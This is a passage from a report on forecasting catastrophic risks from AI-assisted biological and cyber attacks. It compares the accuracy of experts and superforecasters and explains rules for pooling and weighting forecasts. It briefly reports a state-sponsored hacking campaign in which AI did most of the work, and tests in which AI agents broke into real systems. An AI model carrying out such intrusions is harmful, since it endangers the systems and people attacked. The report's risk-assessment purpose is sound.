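Three years later, in December 2008, another group of policy experts, a US commission, made a bolder forecast that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction by the end of 2013. It thought they were more likely to obtain a biological weapon than a nuclear one (D'Agostino and Martin, 2009, *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*). No such attack occurred in those five years. When the commission repeated its warning in early 2010, other specialists argued in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists'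 *Biological Threats* (2010) that it exaggerated the bioterrorist threat. Events since then favour the dissenters, who were also policy experts. However, the commission's miss adds little to the case against Lugar's respondents, because the two forecasts covered many of the same years without an attack.

The experts in the 2015 Delphi study disagreed widely about the chance of a large biological attack in the next ten years. That period ended in 2025, again without one, so the participants trained in biology, who had tended to think an attack less likely, should have the better scores. Their advantage is small. If a biologist had said 10% and a policy analyst 40%, the biologist would have given a 90% chance to what happened and the analyst 60%, a ratio of 1.5 to 1.

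It is also unclear what the biologists were right about. Their low estimates in 2015 may have reflected a belief that the laboratory work was too hard for terrorists, or a belief that few people want to use such weapons, which is a judgement about motives rather than biology. The second explanation may be more likely, because the virologists who forecast the Active Site trial expected far too many novices to succeed, although they were different people answering a different question ten years later.

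For policy experts, the record is a reason to discount confident predictions of an imminent attack, but it is not enough to determine whether the yearly risk is closer to 0.1% or 1%.

### Superforecasters and intelligence analysts

Superforecasters earned their reputation by forecasting events that happen more often than biological attacks. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament with several hundred questions about world events, most of which resolved within a year. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won with volunteer forecasters and called roughly the top 2% of them "superforecasters". The project's forecasts were reportedly about 30% more accurate than those of intelligence analysts who could read classified material.

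Later critics pointed out that this comparison involved two ways of combining forecasts as well as two groups of people, which weakens the case for preferring forecasting skill to inside knowledge. The project's figure came from its best formula for pooling many volunteers' probabilities, while the analysts' figure came from an internal prediction market. In such a market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability. Prediction markets work badly with few traders, and few analysts traded. When the volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts.

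The fairer conclusion is that skilled outsiders with public information can roughly match analysts with secret information at forecasting world events in the near term. This may be because secret information seldom helps with such questions, or because analysts give it too much weight because it is secret. Neither explanation applies easily to uplift, where the private knowledge is different. A virologist who says that a step in a protocol will fail has usually seen it fail, and an outsider can't get that information from the news.

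### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a direct comparison between superforecasters and specialists because both answered the same questions under the same rules. The Forecasting Research Institute designed it to find out whether people who disagree about catastrophic risks can persuade one another, and whether people who forecast short-run questions accurately tend to hold particular views about long-run ones. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts within their own group of superforecasters or specialists, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, which gave specialists a reason to share useful knowledge.

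The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. These questions were about bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose average was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

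The overall tie hides a large difference on AI. Three questions asked how well language models would score on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth asked when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

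| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more on every question. Multiplying each group's four probabilities together gives about 0.2% for the domain experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters, a ratio of roughly 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. This treats the four outcomes as independent, but they shared one cause, the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models. Counting them as a single surprise would bring the ratio closer to 3 to 1, and the right figure is somewhere between the two.

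The experts' advantage might come from knowing AI systems, or from a general tendency to expect rapid progress in one's own field. The climate questions help to separate these explanations, because domain experts again expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but this time their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, against forecasts of 320,000 tonnes by superforecasters and 600,000 by experts.

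The experts may therefore have succeeded on AI partly because they were enthusiastic about a field that happened to progress quickly. On this record, an AI researcher's forecast of next year's models deserves more weight than a superforecaster's, but the record can't show how well the same researcher would do if progress slowed down. Some questions on which the two groups differed more will resolve in 2030. For example, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the domain experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

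Individual forecasters, whether superforecasters or specialists, failed to beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts did improve accuracy a good deal. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. These rules do well on such questions and badly when something breaks the trend. Few experts claim to foresee exactly when a trend will break, so it is still reasonable to ask any expert who departs from one to explain why.

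Accuracy on the 38 questions was also nearly uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-run catastrophic risk, so an official can't use the scores to decide which side of that dispute to trust.

### Forecasting AI in 2025

A later survey tested people who were much closer to AI. Early in 2025, 421 people forecast how AI would do by the end of the year, and the research group Epoch AI reviewed the results. Most had heard about the survey from the newsletter or social media posts of the organisation that ran it, AI Digest. Nearly three quarters reported professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The medians were:

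| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
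| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These are good forecasts of test scores in a fast-moving field. Two were almost exact, and the software forecast was a little too high, so the group didn't underestimate everything. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later, and the small difference between them favoured the second group.

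Among the benchmarks, forecasters were furthest off on cybersecurity. The best score at the time of the forecast was 35%. The median forecaster expected it to rise by 27 points, and it rose by 47. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations forecasters gave and found two likely causes. Some forecasters had a general sense that the tasks were hard and did not extrapolate from earlier scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. A policy expert might have caught the second mistake, since it was about how companies behave.

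Forecasters were less accurate about real-world outcomes than about test results. They underestimated revenue by nearly half and expected about three times as much public concern as there was. Many also gave ranges they thought 80% likely to contain the answer. About 87% of these ranges contained the RE-Bench result, 70% the Cybench result and only 58% the revenue figure. Revenue therefore surprised many forecasters even though they had allowed for uncertainty, but these percentages can't measure anyone's calibration because each question had only one outcome.

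One survey question was closely related to uplift. It asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' potential to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" in 2025. A high rating meant, among other things, that a model could enable someone with basic training in a relevant field to create such a threat. The median forecast was 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. Two other questions about OpenAI's ratings also resolved yes, with median forecasts of 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy. The three medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time.

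OpenAI's rating shows that forecasters misjudged when the company would act, and perhaps how good its models' biological advice had become. It doesn't establish Epoch AI's conclusion that forecasters underestimated how much language models could help non-experts, because OpenAI decided the rating itself, and a company can reasonably take precautions at a 20% chance of real uplift. In the Active Site trial that year, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help.

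### Cyberattacks in 2026

Cyber forecasts should be easier to score than biological ones because attacks happen every day, but the published questions seldom isolate what AI contributes. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) is one of the questions that come closest to doing so. It opened in December 2025, and 67 people made 327 forecasts of whether such an attack would disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026. The crowd's final probability was 4%, and the question resolved as no.

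The Brier score for that final forecast is 0.0016, which is excellent but is little evidence of skill, because the crowd gave its last figure when only a few hours or days remained for an attack to happen and be reported. The outcome also barely distinguishes between earlier opinions. A person who had said 4% gave a 0.96 probability to there being no attack, and one who had said 20% gave it 0.80, so the outcome favours the first by only 1.2 to 1. RAND's archive doesn't show individual forecasts, so readers can't use it to compare penetration testers with generalists.

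Each of the question's conditions could have produced the "no". Two were easy to meet, since a two-hour outage was enough to count as disruption and AI-written phishing messages were enough to count as use of AI. But someone credible also had to attribute the attack to a state and publicly describe it as AI-enabled. Spying did not count, which excluded campaigns like the one Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI do 80 to 90% of the work. A forecaster who correctly predicted "no" might have believed that states rarely disrupt infrastructure, that AI adds little to their attacks, or that victims rarely learn whether the attackers used AI. Only the second belief concerns uplift, and only uplift to skilled government hackers, because the question excluded ordinary criminals.

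During tests in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real computer systems. This disproved the view that AI could exploit flaws only in practice environments, where the organisers have planted something to find. The break-ins also support the AI specialists who expected hacking skill to grow quickly, and suggest that the high Cybench scores reflected more than skill at competition puzzles.

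The tests don't show how many unskilled attackers would benefit, because no novice took part, with or without AI. Professionals set them up, chose the tools and paid for the computing. A criminal with an ordinary account may face safeguards that the testers switched off.

An AI system's performance on its own can understate or overstate how much it helps people. In the experiment by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, the model never reached the internal network alone, yet people with some testing experience did much better with its help. A more capable agent could break in without assistance but get worse results when a beginner kept interrupting it. A beginner might also just start the agent and let it work, and would then succeed about as often as the agent does alone. Incidents in which nobody was using the AI can't show which of these is typical, because that depends on how people use it.

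The incidents also improve someone's track record only if that person gave them a probability beforehand. Many people can now point to an old warning that AI would get out of control, but many of them also gave other warnings that did not come true.

### Questions about AI and questions about people

Domain experts predicted AI benchmark results more accurately than superforecasters did. In the laboratory trial, however, superforecasters came much closer than virologists to predicting how many novices would succeed without AI. One possible explanation is that people who know AI can predict how models will progress, while superforecasters are better at judging what ordinary people will manage to do.

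Superforecasters' tendency to expect modest change and modest success could also explain these results, though it is a less flattering explanation. This tendency helped them with forecasts about green hydrogen, carbon capture and novices' lab work, but hurt them with forecasts about language models. If it is the whole explanation, they will do badly on uplift once AI starts to make a large difference to beginners, because they will underestimate that change as they underestimated progress in language models.

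Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would help tell these explanations apart. If few novices with AI succeed, as forecasters now expect, that would be evidence that forecasters understand what holds novices back. A much higher success rate would look more like the forecasters' misses on benchmarks. Cyber needs a similar test in which complete beginners work on a realistic network, and penetration testers, threat analysts, AI researchers and superforecasters all state their probabilities beforehand.

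## Tests of averaging

Until repeat trials show who forecasts uplift best, an official can combine everyone's forecasts instead of choosing one forecaster. This usually works better than relying on one person picked in advance. But there are several ways to average, and for rare catastrophes the results can differ several-fold.

### The main pooling rules

A *pooling rule* is a formula that turns several people's probabilities into one. Suppose n experts give the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ. The simplest rule is the arithmetic mean:

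P = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The mean is the right answer if one expert has a sound model of the problem, the others add nothing, and nobody has any idea which expert has the sound model.

The median is the middle forecast, or the midpoint of the middle two if the number of forecasts is even. It ignores how far away the other forecasts are, which makes sense if outlying forecasts are more often mistakes than signs of special knowledge.

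The geometric mean of odds works with each expert's odds, o = p / (1 − p). It multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root, and turns the result back into a probability:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

P = O / (1 + O)

Taking the geometric mean of the odds is the same as averaging their logarithms, so a move from 1% to 0.1% counts about as much as a move from 1% to 10%. Using this rule means assuming that people who give extreme probabilities usually have strong evidence for them.

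All three rules give an answer between the lowest forecast and the highest. *Extremizing* can go outside that range by pushing the pooled forecast away from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. If the power is 2, a pooled forecast of 70% becomes 84%, and 30% becomes 16%. Extremizing assumes that each expert is cautious because they know only part of the evidence, and that together they know more than any one of them.

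### Pooling forecasts of a rare risk

Suppose three experts put the chance of a human-caused epidemic next year at 0.005%, 0.3% and 1%. Then a fourth joins the panel and says 10%.

| Rule | Three experts | Four experts |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.435% | 2.83% |
| Median | 0.3% | 0.65% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.115% | 0.36% |

Adding the newcomer multiplies the mean by 6.5, the geometric mean by about three and the median by about two. The mean of a small panel like this mostly reflects its most worried member's estimate. Here, the newcomer's estimate contributes 2.5 of the 2.83 percentage points. The geometric mean is more sensitive to very low estimates. If the first expert had said 0.00005%, the three-person mean would still be about 0.43%, but the geometric mean would fall from 0.115% to about 0.025%.

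With four experts, the mean is almost eight times the geometric mean. If such an epidemic would kill 100,000 people, the mean implies about 2,800 expected deaths a year and the geometric mean about 360. Switching from the second expert to the third would change the estimate by a factor of only 3.3. The choice of averaging rule can therefore matter as much as the choice of expert, though it gets much less attention.

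The best rule depends on why the fourth expert said 10%. That expert may deserve even more weight than the mean gives them if they have seen secret evidence of a weapons programme, but deserves almost none if they write 10% for anything that seems unlikely. Random errors also tend to raise the mean of low probabilities, because a person who really believes 0.1% can err a long way up but hardly at all down. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* points out that the median avoids this problem, and that averaging log-odds arguably does too. This upward bias may partly explain why the average ten-year forecast of a biological attack in Lugar's survey was 32.6% when the median was 20%. With only four forecasts, the official should simply ask the fourth expert to explain the 10%.

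### Whether to average probabilities or odds

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5% when it should be 100%. The arithmetic mean gives each event a third. This flaw is harmless if an official wants a single number for a single risk, but it matters more if the official pools separate forecasts for laboratory accidents, state attacks and terrorism, because the parts may not add up to the pooled total.

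The essay also argues that decisions depend on probabilities, not log-odds. Expected harm triples if a risk rises from 1% to 3%, whereas the difference between 0.01% and one in a billion hardly affects it. This is a good reason to take the worried expert seriously, but it doesn't show that that expert is well informed. One reader replied with the example of ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten, so the mean is about 1% and a ticket looks like a bargain. Another reader simulated forecasters who followed the same evidence but stopped at different times. Those who had seen the most tended to give the most extreme probabilities, and averaging log-odds worked better.

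Tests on real forecasts also give conflicting results. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. Their formula, which averages log-odds and then extremizes the result using a single parameter, beat several widely used rules. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) instead found that averaging probabilities worked better for AI forecasters. It tested whether the pooled forecasts of two weaker LLMs were at least as good as a stronger model's. With fitted weights, averaging probabilities succeeded for 772 of 1,121 pairs, and averaging log-odds succeeded for 291.

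Neither result provides much evidence about one-in-a-thousand risks, because 69 events are far too few to test forecasts that low. An official pooling such forecasts should therefore use more than one averaging rule, and treat a safeguard that looks worthwhile under only one of them as a close call.

### When to extremize

Whether extremizing helps depends on how much the experts' evidence overlaps. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives the example of a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it flipped and come up heads. Each correctly puts the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. The pooled answer should also be 2/3 if they watched the same flip, but 4/5 if they watched separate flips. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so no formula that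 uses only the forecasts can give the right answer in both.

*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that the average forecast of close collaborators needs little extremizing, while the average of forecasts from very different sources needs a lot. On that basis, if two virologists from the same laboratory agree, an official should adopt a view hardly more extreme than theirs. The official should go further when a virologist and a threat analyst reach the same view from separate evidence.

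Pushing a forecast away from 50% can be badly wrong for rare risks. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) describes extremizing as pushing the average away from the *prior*, the probability people would have given before seeing their own evidence. Suppose the prior for some attack is 0.1%, and two experts with independent evidence each raise it to 0.3%. Each expert's evidence triples the odds, so the two together should raise them ninefold, to about 0.9%. Squaring the pooled odds, as if the experts had started at 50%, gives about 0.0009%, which is a thousand times too low and below the prior, even though both experts raised their estimates.

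Extremizing is hard to use in this debate because experts on AI and biological attacks don't agree on a prior. It is better suited to questions like whether a model will pass some test by next summer, where forecasts are closer to 50% and outcomes are known soon enough to check the formula.

### Why averaging works and when it stops working

Jack Soll, who studies group judgment at Duke University, asks his classes how many dollars' worth of nickels would fit in a 1.5-litre water bottle. The answer is $69. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, reports that guesses range from $20 to $2,000 but average $70. One student's guess is off by $45 on average, the mean of two students' guesses by $35, and the mean of three by $30. Averaging helps because some guesses are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. If everyone guesses too low, the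 average will also be too low.

The benefit depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. Suppose each expert's error averages zero and has variance σ², and any two experts' errors have correlation r, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistake. The variance of the average of n experts is:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If r is 0, averaging 20 experts cuts the variance to σ²/20. If r is 0.6, it cuts the variance only to 0.62σ², which makes the 20 experts equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. Adding more experts hardly helps, because the variance never falls below rσ². At that correlation, even an entire profession is equivalent to fewer than 1.7 independent experts. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed more generally that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller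 number of independent ones.

Averaging works better when a panel includes different kinds of expert. Suppose each expert's error has variance σ². If the errors of 20 experts all have a correlation of 0.6 with one another, their average has a variance of 0.62σ². If the panel instead has ten virologists and ten threat analysts, with a correlation of 0.6 within each group and 0 between the groups, the variance falls to 0.32σ², about the same as for three independent experts. Less accurate people can also be worth including. The average of five judges with unrelated errors, each with variance 2σ², has a variance of 0.4σ², which is lower than that of the 20 experts whose errors are all correlated.

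Discussion can raise the correlation. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) notes that people's predictions become more alike when they can see one another's, which can make the crowd do worse. Biorisk forecasters moved closer together after they saw the Active Site result and one another's answers. They learned some of that from the trial, but an official can't tell how much unless the organisers keep the forecasts people made before they talked.

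Averaging forecasts does not remove an error that all the forecasters share, as forecasts of AI progress show. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panelists predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The three groups had very different backgrounds and their medians were within half an hour of each other, but most of the increase they expected by the end of the year had happened in 18 days.

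Forecasters put the VCT threshold years too late, and they had underestimated AI progress in other cases too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes forecasts of AI test scores that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters guessed too low. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved their calibration, but superforecasters were still underestimating progress.

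When all forecasters err in the same direction, no pooling rule that stays within the range of their forecasts can correct the error, and extremizing makes it worse. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by the time it did. Extremizing by squaring the odds would have lowered that to 0.06%.

A wider range of forecasters might have helped. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic about the past 18 months, while almost everyone else was too pessimistic. A panel that included some of these leaders would have had errors in both directions. They have an obvious interest in making AI sound powerful, but their forecasts can still improve an average because their errors differ from other people's. Taking the median would have lost most of that benefit if only a few of them had taken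 part.

### How much averaging has gained

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that taking the median of participants' forecasts in the 2022 tournament raised accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasts. If individual scores followed a bell curve, that would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 84th. Taking the median improved accuracy more than five times as much as replacing the least accurate group of participants with the most accurate would have. But the median forecasts showed no advantage over extending the current trend.

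Forecasts about infectious disease, a field closer to biosecurity, give a similar result. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* compared individuals with the crowd on 54 questions, using a version of the Brier score in which lower is better. Guessing scored 0.465 and the average forecaster scored 0.466. The plain average of everyone's forecasts scored 0.331, and only six individuals beat it. Averaging only the most recent 30% of forecasts lowered the score to 0.276. This is a reason to leave out uplift estimates that people made with last year's models in mind, even if that makes the panel much smaller.

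In *Wisdom of crowds*, Reia and Fontanari (2020) examined decades of forecasts by professional economists and found that the crowd's average beat every individual less than 2% of the time, and beat most individuals in less than 70% of forecasts. They conclude that the advantage is too modest to justify the attention it gets. But they scored each forecast separately, and on any one forecast somebody is likely to beat the average by luck, which helps an official only if they know beforehand who it will be.

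### Averaging a few good judges

In January 2006, the *Wall Street Journal* named Sung Won Sohn the most accurate of its panel of about 50 economists over the previous six months. In the next six months, he ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) uses his case to introduce a compromise between following the best forecaster and averaging everyone. The method ranks people by past accuracy and averages the judgments of the top few, usually three to six.

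They tested this on about 31,700 estimates of quantities such as temperatures and prices, made in laboratory experiments, and on about 28,000 forecasts that economists made between 1969 and 2009. Each ranking used only earlier performance, so luck on the question being scored could not raise anyone's rank. The small groups consistently beat the top-ranked individual and did at least as well as the whole panel. Choosing several people is safer than choosing one because the official only has to find some of the better judges, and their errors still partly cancel.

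Recent AI forecasting results also favour small teams. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares AI systems with ten professional forecasters on the site Metaculus. A team of the top ten AI systems finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, effectively a tie, while a team of all 274 finished 12.08 points behind. The AI systems probably differ in quality far more than a panel of experienced biosecurity specialists would, so selecting the best specialists should help less.

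The most accurate people aren't always the most useful to add to a group, since someone who always agrees with the crowd doesn't change its answer. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* therefore scores people by how much they contribute relative to the group. With 1,233 judges and almost 200 current events, keeping only the positive contributors and weighting them by their contribution worked better than weighting everyone equally or by their own accuracy.

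Hardly anyone has enough scored forecasts on uplift to be ranked. The economists got results every quarter, but the people who predicted the Active Site trial have been scored on only one experiment. When the next trial starts, an organiser could still publish the average forecast of the 15 most accurate of them alongside the full panel's. This would test selection fairly, because the organiser would have chosen the 15 before anyone knew the new result.

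### Whether experts are peers

Philosophers have a different argument for equal weights, which doesn't need a record of past forecasts. In an example from David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Apart from the disagreement, neither has any reason to think the other made the mistake, so each should become about as confident in the friend's answer as in their own. An official who listens to two equally reliable experts has even less reason to favour one of them, because neither answer is the official's own.

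This argument applies to *epistemic peers*, people with equally good evidence who are equally good at judging it. Experts on uplift aren't peers on every question. If a virologist is 90% sure that a model's advice would ruin an experiment, and a threat analyst who has no idea says 50%, averaging the two to 70% throws away most of what the virologist knows. The analyst may know more about how many people would attempt an attack.

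The objection is sound, but it helps only if the official can tell who is better on which question. *Modeling Expertise in Group Decisions* notes that recognising experts is hard, because perceived and actual expertise may differ and the differences may be too small to matter. Many people would have chosen virologists to predict how novices would do in a laboratory, but the virologists' forecasts of the success rates were the furthest off. Equal weights are therefore a sensible starting point for forecasts that mix several kinds of knowledge, such as the overall chance of an epidemic, but they make much less sense for a technical claim that only one person on the panel can check.

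Giving each person equal weight doesn't give each kind of expertise equal weight. A plain average of the 2025 biorisk survey's 46 experts and 22 superforecasters would give the experts 68% of the weight. The eight people whose only relevant expertise was in laboratory biology would get 12%. These weights result from who accepted the invitation, not from a decision about how much laboratory experience should count. An organiser can avoid this by averaging within each group and then across groups, but then has to defend the choice of groups.

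### What an average hides

An average can be a number that nobody believes. In the 2022 tournament, the median biorisk expert gave a 1% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.01%. The mean of the two is about 0.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 0.1%. Neither figure represents a view of how the world works that someone could examine and criticise.

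The next laboratory trial could raise the same problem. Suppose half the experts think poor manual skill stopped novices in 2025, and expect 6% of people with LLMs to succeed in a repeat. The other half blame bad advice, which newer models have partly fixed, and expect 25%. In a group of 77, the first camp expects about five successes and the second about 19. The average forecast is 15.5%, or 12 successes, so an official who relies on it would be planning for a result that both camps consider unlikely.

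The two camps would also spend money differently. Limiting what newer models will say about laboratory problems is more valuable if the main barrier was bad advice than if it was manual skill. If it was manual skill, it may be better to watch who gets hands-on training. If 18 people succeed, the official should also trust the second camp more on related questions, but can do so only if somebody kept the camps' forecasts separate.

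A published median can also hide a minority view that turns out to be more accurate. In late 2025, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. That was only five of 15 problems, but it showed that the median forecast was far too low.

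People who commission forecasts may not want to see such disagreement. In an experiment that Soll described at Duke, participants who saw only their consultants' specialties preferred a varied group, while those who saw only the predictions put more trust in consultants who agreed. An official who also puts more trust in consultants who agree will be most confident in a panel whose members all learned from the same sources.

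Investigating why forecasts disagree can work better than averaging them. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) ran an AI forecasting system ten times on each of 1,610 questions. A single run had an average error score of 0.1182, and the mean, trimmed mean and median of the ten runs all scored about 0.114. The choice of averaging method barely mattered, presumably because ten runs of one system share most of their mistakes. Adding a supervisor that investigated why the runs disagreed and tried to resolve the disagreement improved substantially on the simple mean. A panel organiser could do the same by asking the two camps which step of the laboratory work they expect novices to fail at, then checking their answers against the notebooks from the next trial.

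## Tests of weighting experts by past calibration

Equal weighting gives a panel's worst judge as much influence as its best. *Performance weighting* gives more influence to those who do well on seed questions, whose answers are known to the researchers. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed his version in the late 1980s and called it the *classical model*, by analogy with classical hypothesis testing. Researchers have used it with more than a hundred expert panels, on subjects from volcanoes to aircraft safety (Colson and Cooke 2018, *Expert Elicitation*). It usually performs better than equal weighting on further questions of the same kind. Nobody has shown that it helps with questions about catastrophic misuse of AI, and in the closest test so far, picking out the most accurate people changed the answer very little.

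### How Cooke's model sets the weights

The seed questions come from the experts' own field, and the experts must not already know the answers. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a panel that had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. General-knowledge questions, such as what the population of Venice is, make poor seeds because experts answer them no better than other people do, and a good score doesn't predict good judgement in the expert's own field.

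For each question, the expert gives three numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the first number, a 50% chance that it is below the second and a 95% chance that it is below the third. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is perfectly calibrated, the true value should fall in these bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time, which for 20 seed questions means 1, 9, 9 and 1 times on average.

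Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures how far an expert's results are from that pattern. If N is the number of seed questions and s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true values that fell in each bin, the distance is:

D = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least as large as the one observed, calculated from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert with counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1 has a D of 0 and a score of 1. An expert with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4 has a D of 12.45 and a score of about 0.006. This second expert was badly overconfident, since 8 of their 20 ranges missed the true value although each was supposed to have a 90% chance of containing it.

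Someone could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, which would be of little use to anyone. The model therefore also has an *information score*, which rewards narrow ones. Suppose a seed question asks what percentage of novices will complete a laboratory task, and the scale runs from 0 to 100. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of that scale covered by the expert's four bins, the score for the question is:

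I = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

An expert who answers 10, 30 and 50 scores 0.58, while one who answers 20, 30 and 40, a range half as wide, scores 1.16. The score doesn't depend on the true value, so any expert can raise it by giving a narrower range.

An expert's weight is their calibration score times their average information score, or zero if their calibration score is below a cutoff. Suppose the well-calibrated expert averages 0.58 for information and the overconfident one averages 1.16. Their weights are 0.58 and 0.007, which gives the first expert about 99% of the total. With a cutoff of 0.05, the overconfident expert would get zero weight. The organiser then takes a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions for the question of interest.

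*Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke 2022) describes three ways to choose the cutoff. Analysts can set it at a conventional level such as 0.05 or 0.01, set it so low that every expert counts, or choose whatever value gives the pooled forecast the best score on the seed questions. The last option typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. Cooke includes a cutoff because the theory requires one to ensure that experts get their best long-run score only by stating what they really believe. That guarantee applies to large numbers of questions, and most panels answer about ten.

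Colson and Cooke describe a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes in which calibration weighting gave all the weight to two of nine specialists, split 65% to 35%. The specialists had answered 13 seed questions, and their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 to almost zero. On those questions, the weighted forecast had a calibration score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for equal weights. But both methods gave similar median estimates of the damage, so ignoring the other seven specialists mainly narrowed the range.

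### Calibration scores and Brier scores can disagree

Cooke's model can prefer a forecaster whom the Brier score ranks lower. The virologist who gave ten events a 30% chance each was perfectly calibrated, but the analyst had the better Brier score. *Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) gives a more extreme example. The forecaster with the better Brier score gives chances of rain from 5% to 95%, but it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains otherwise.

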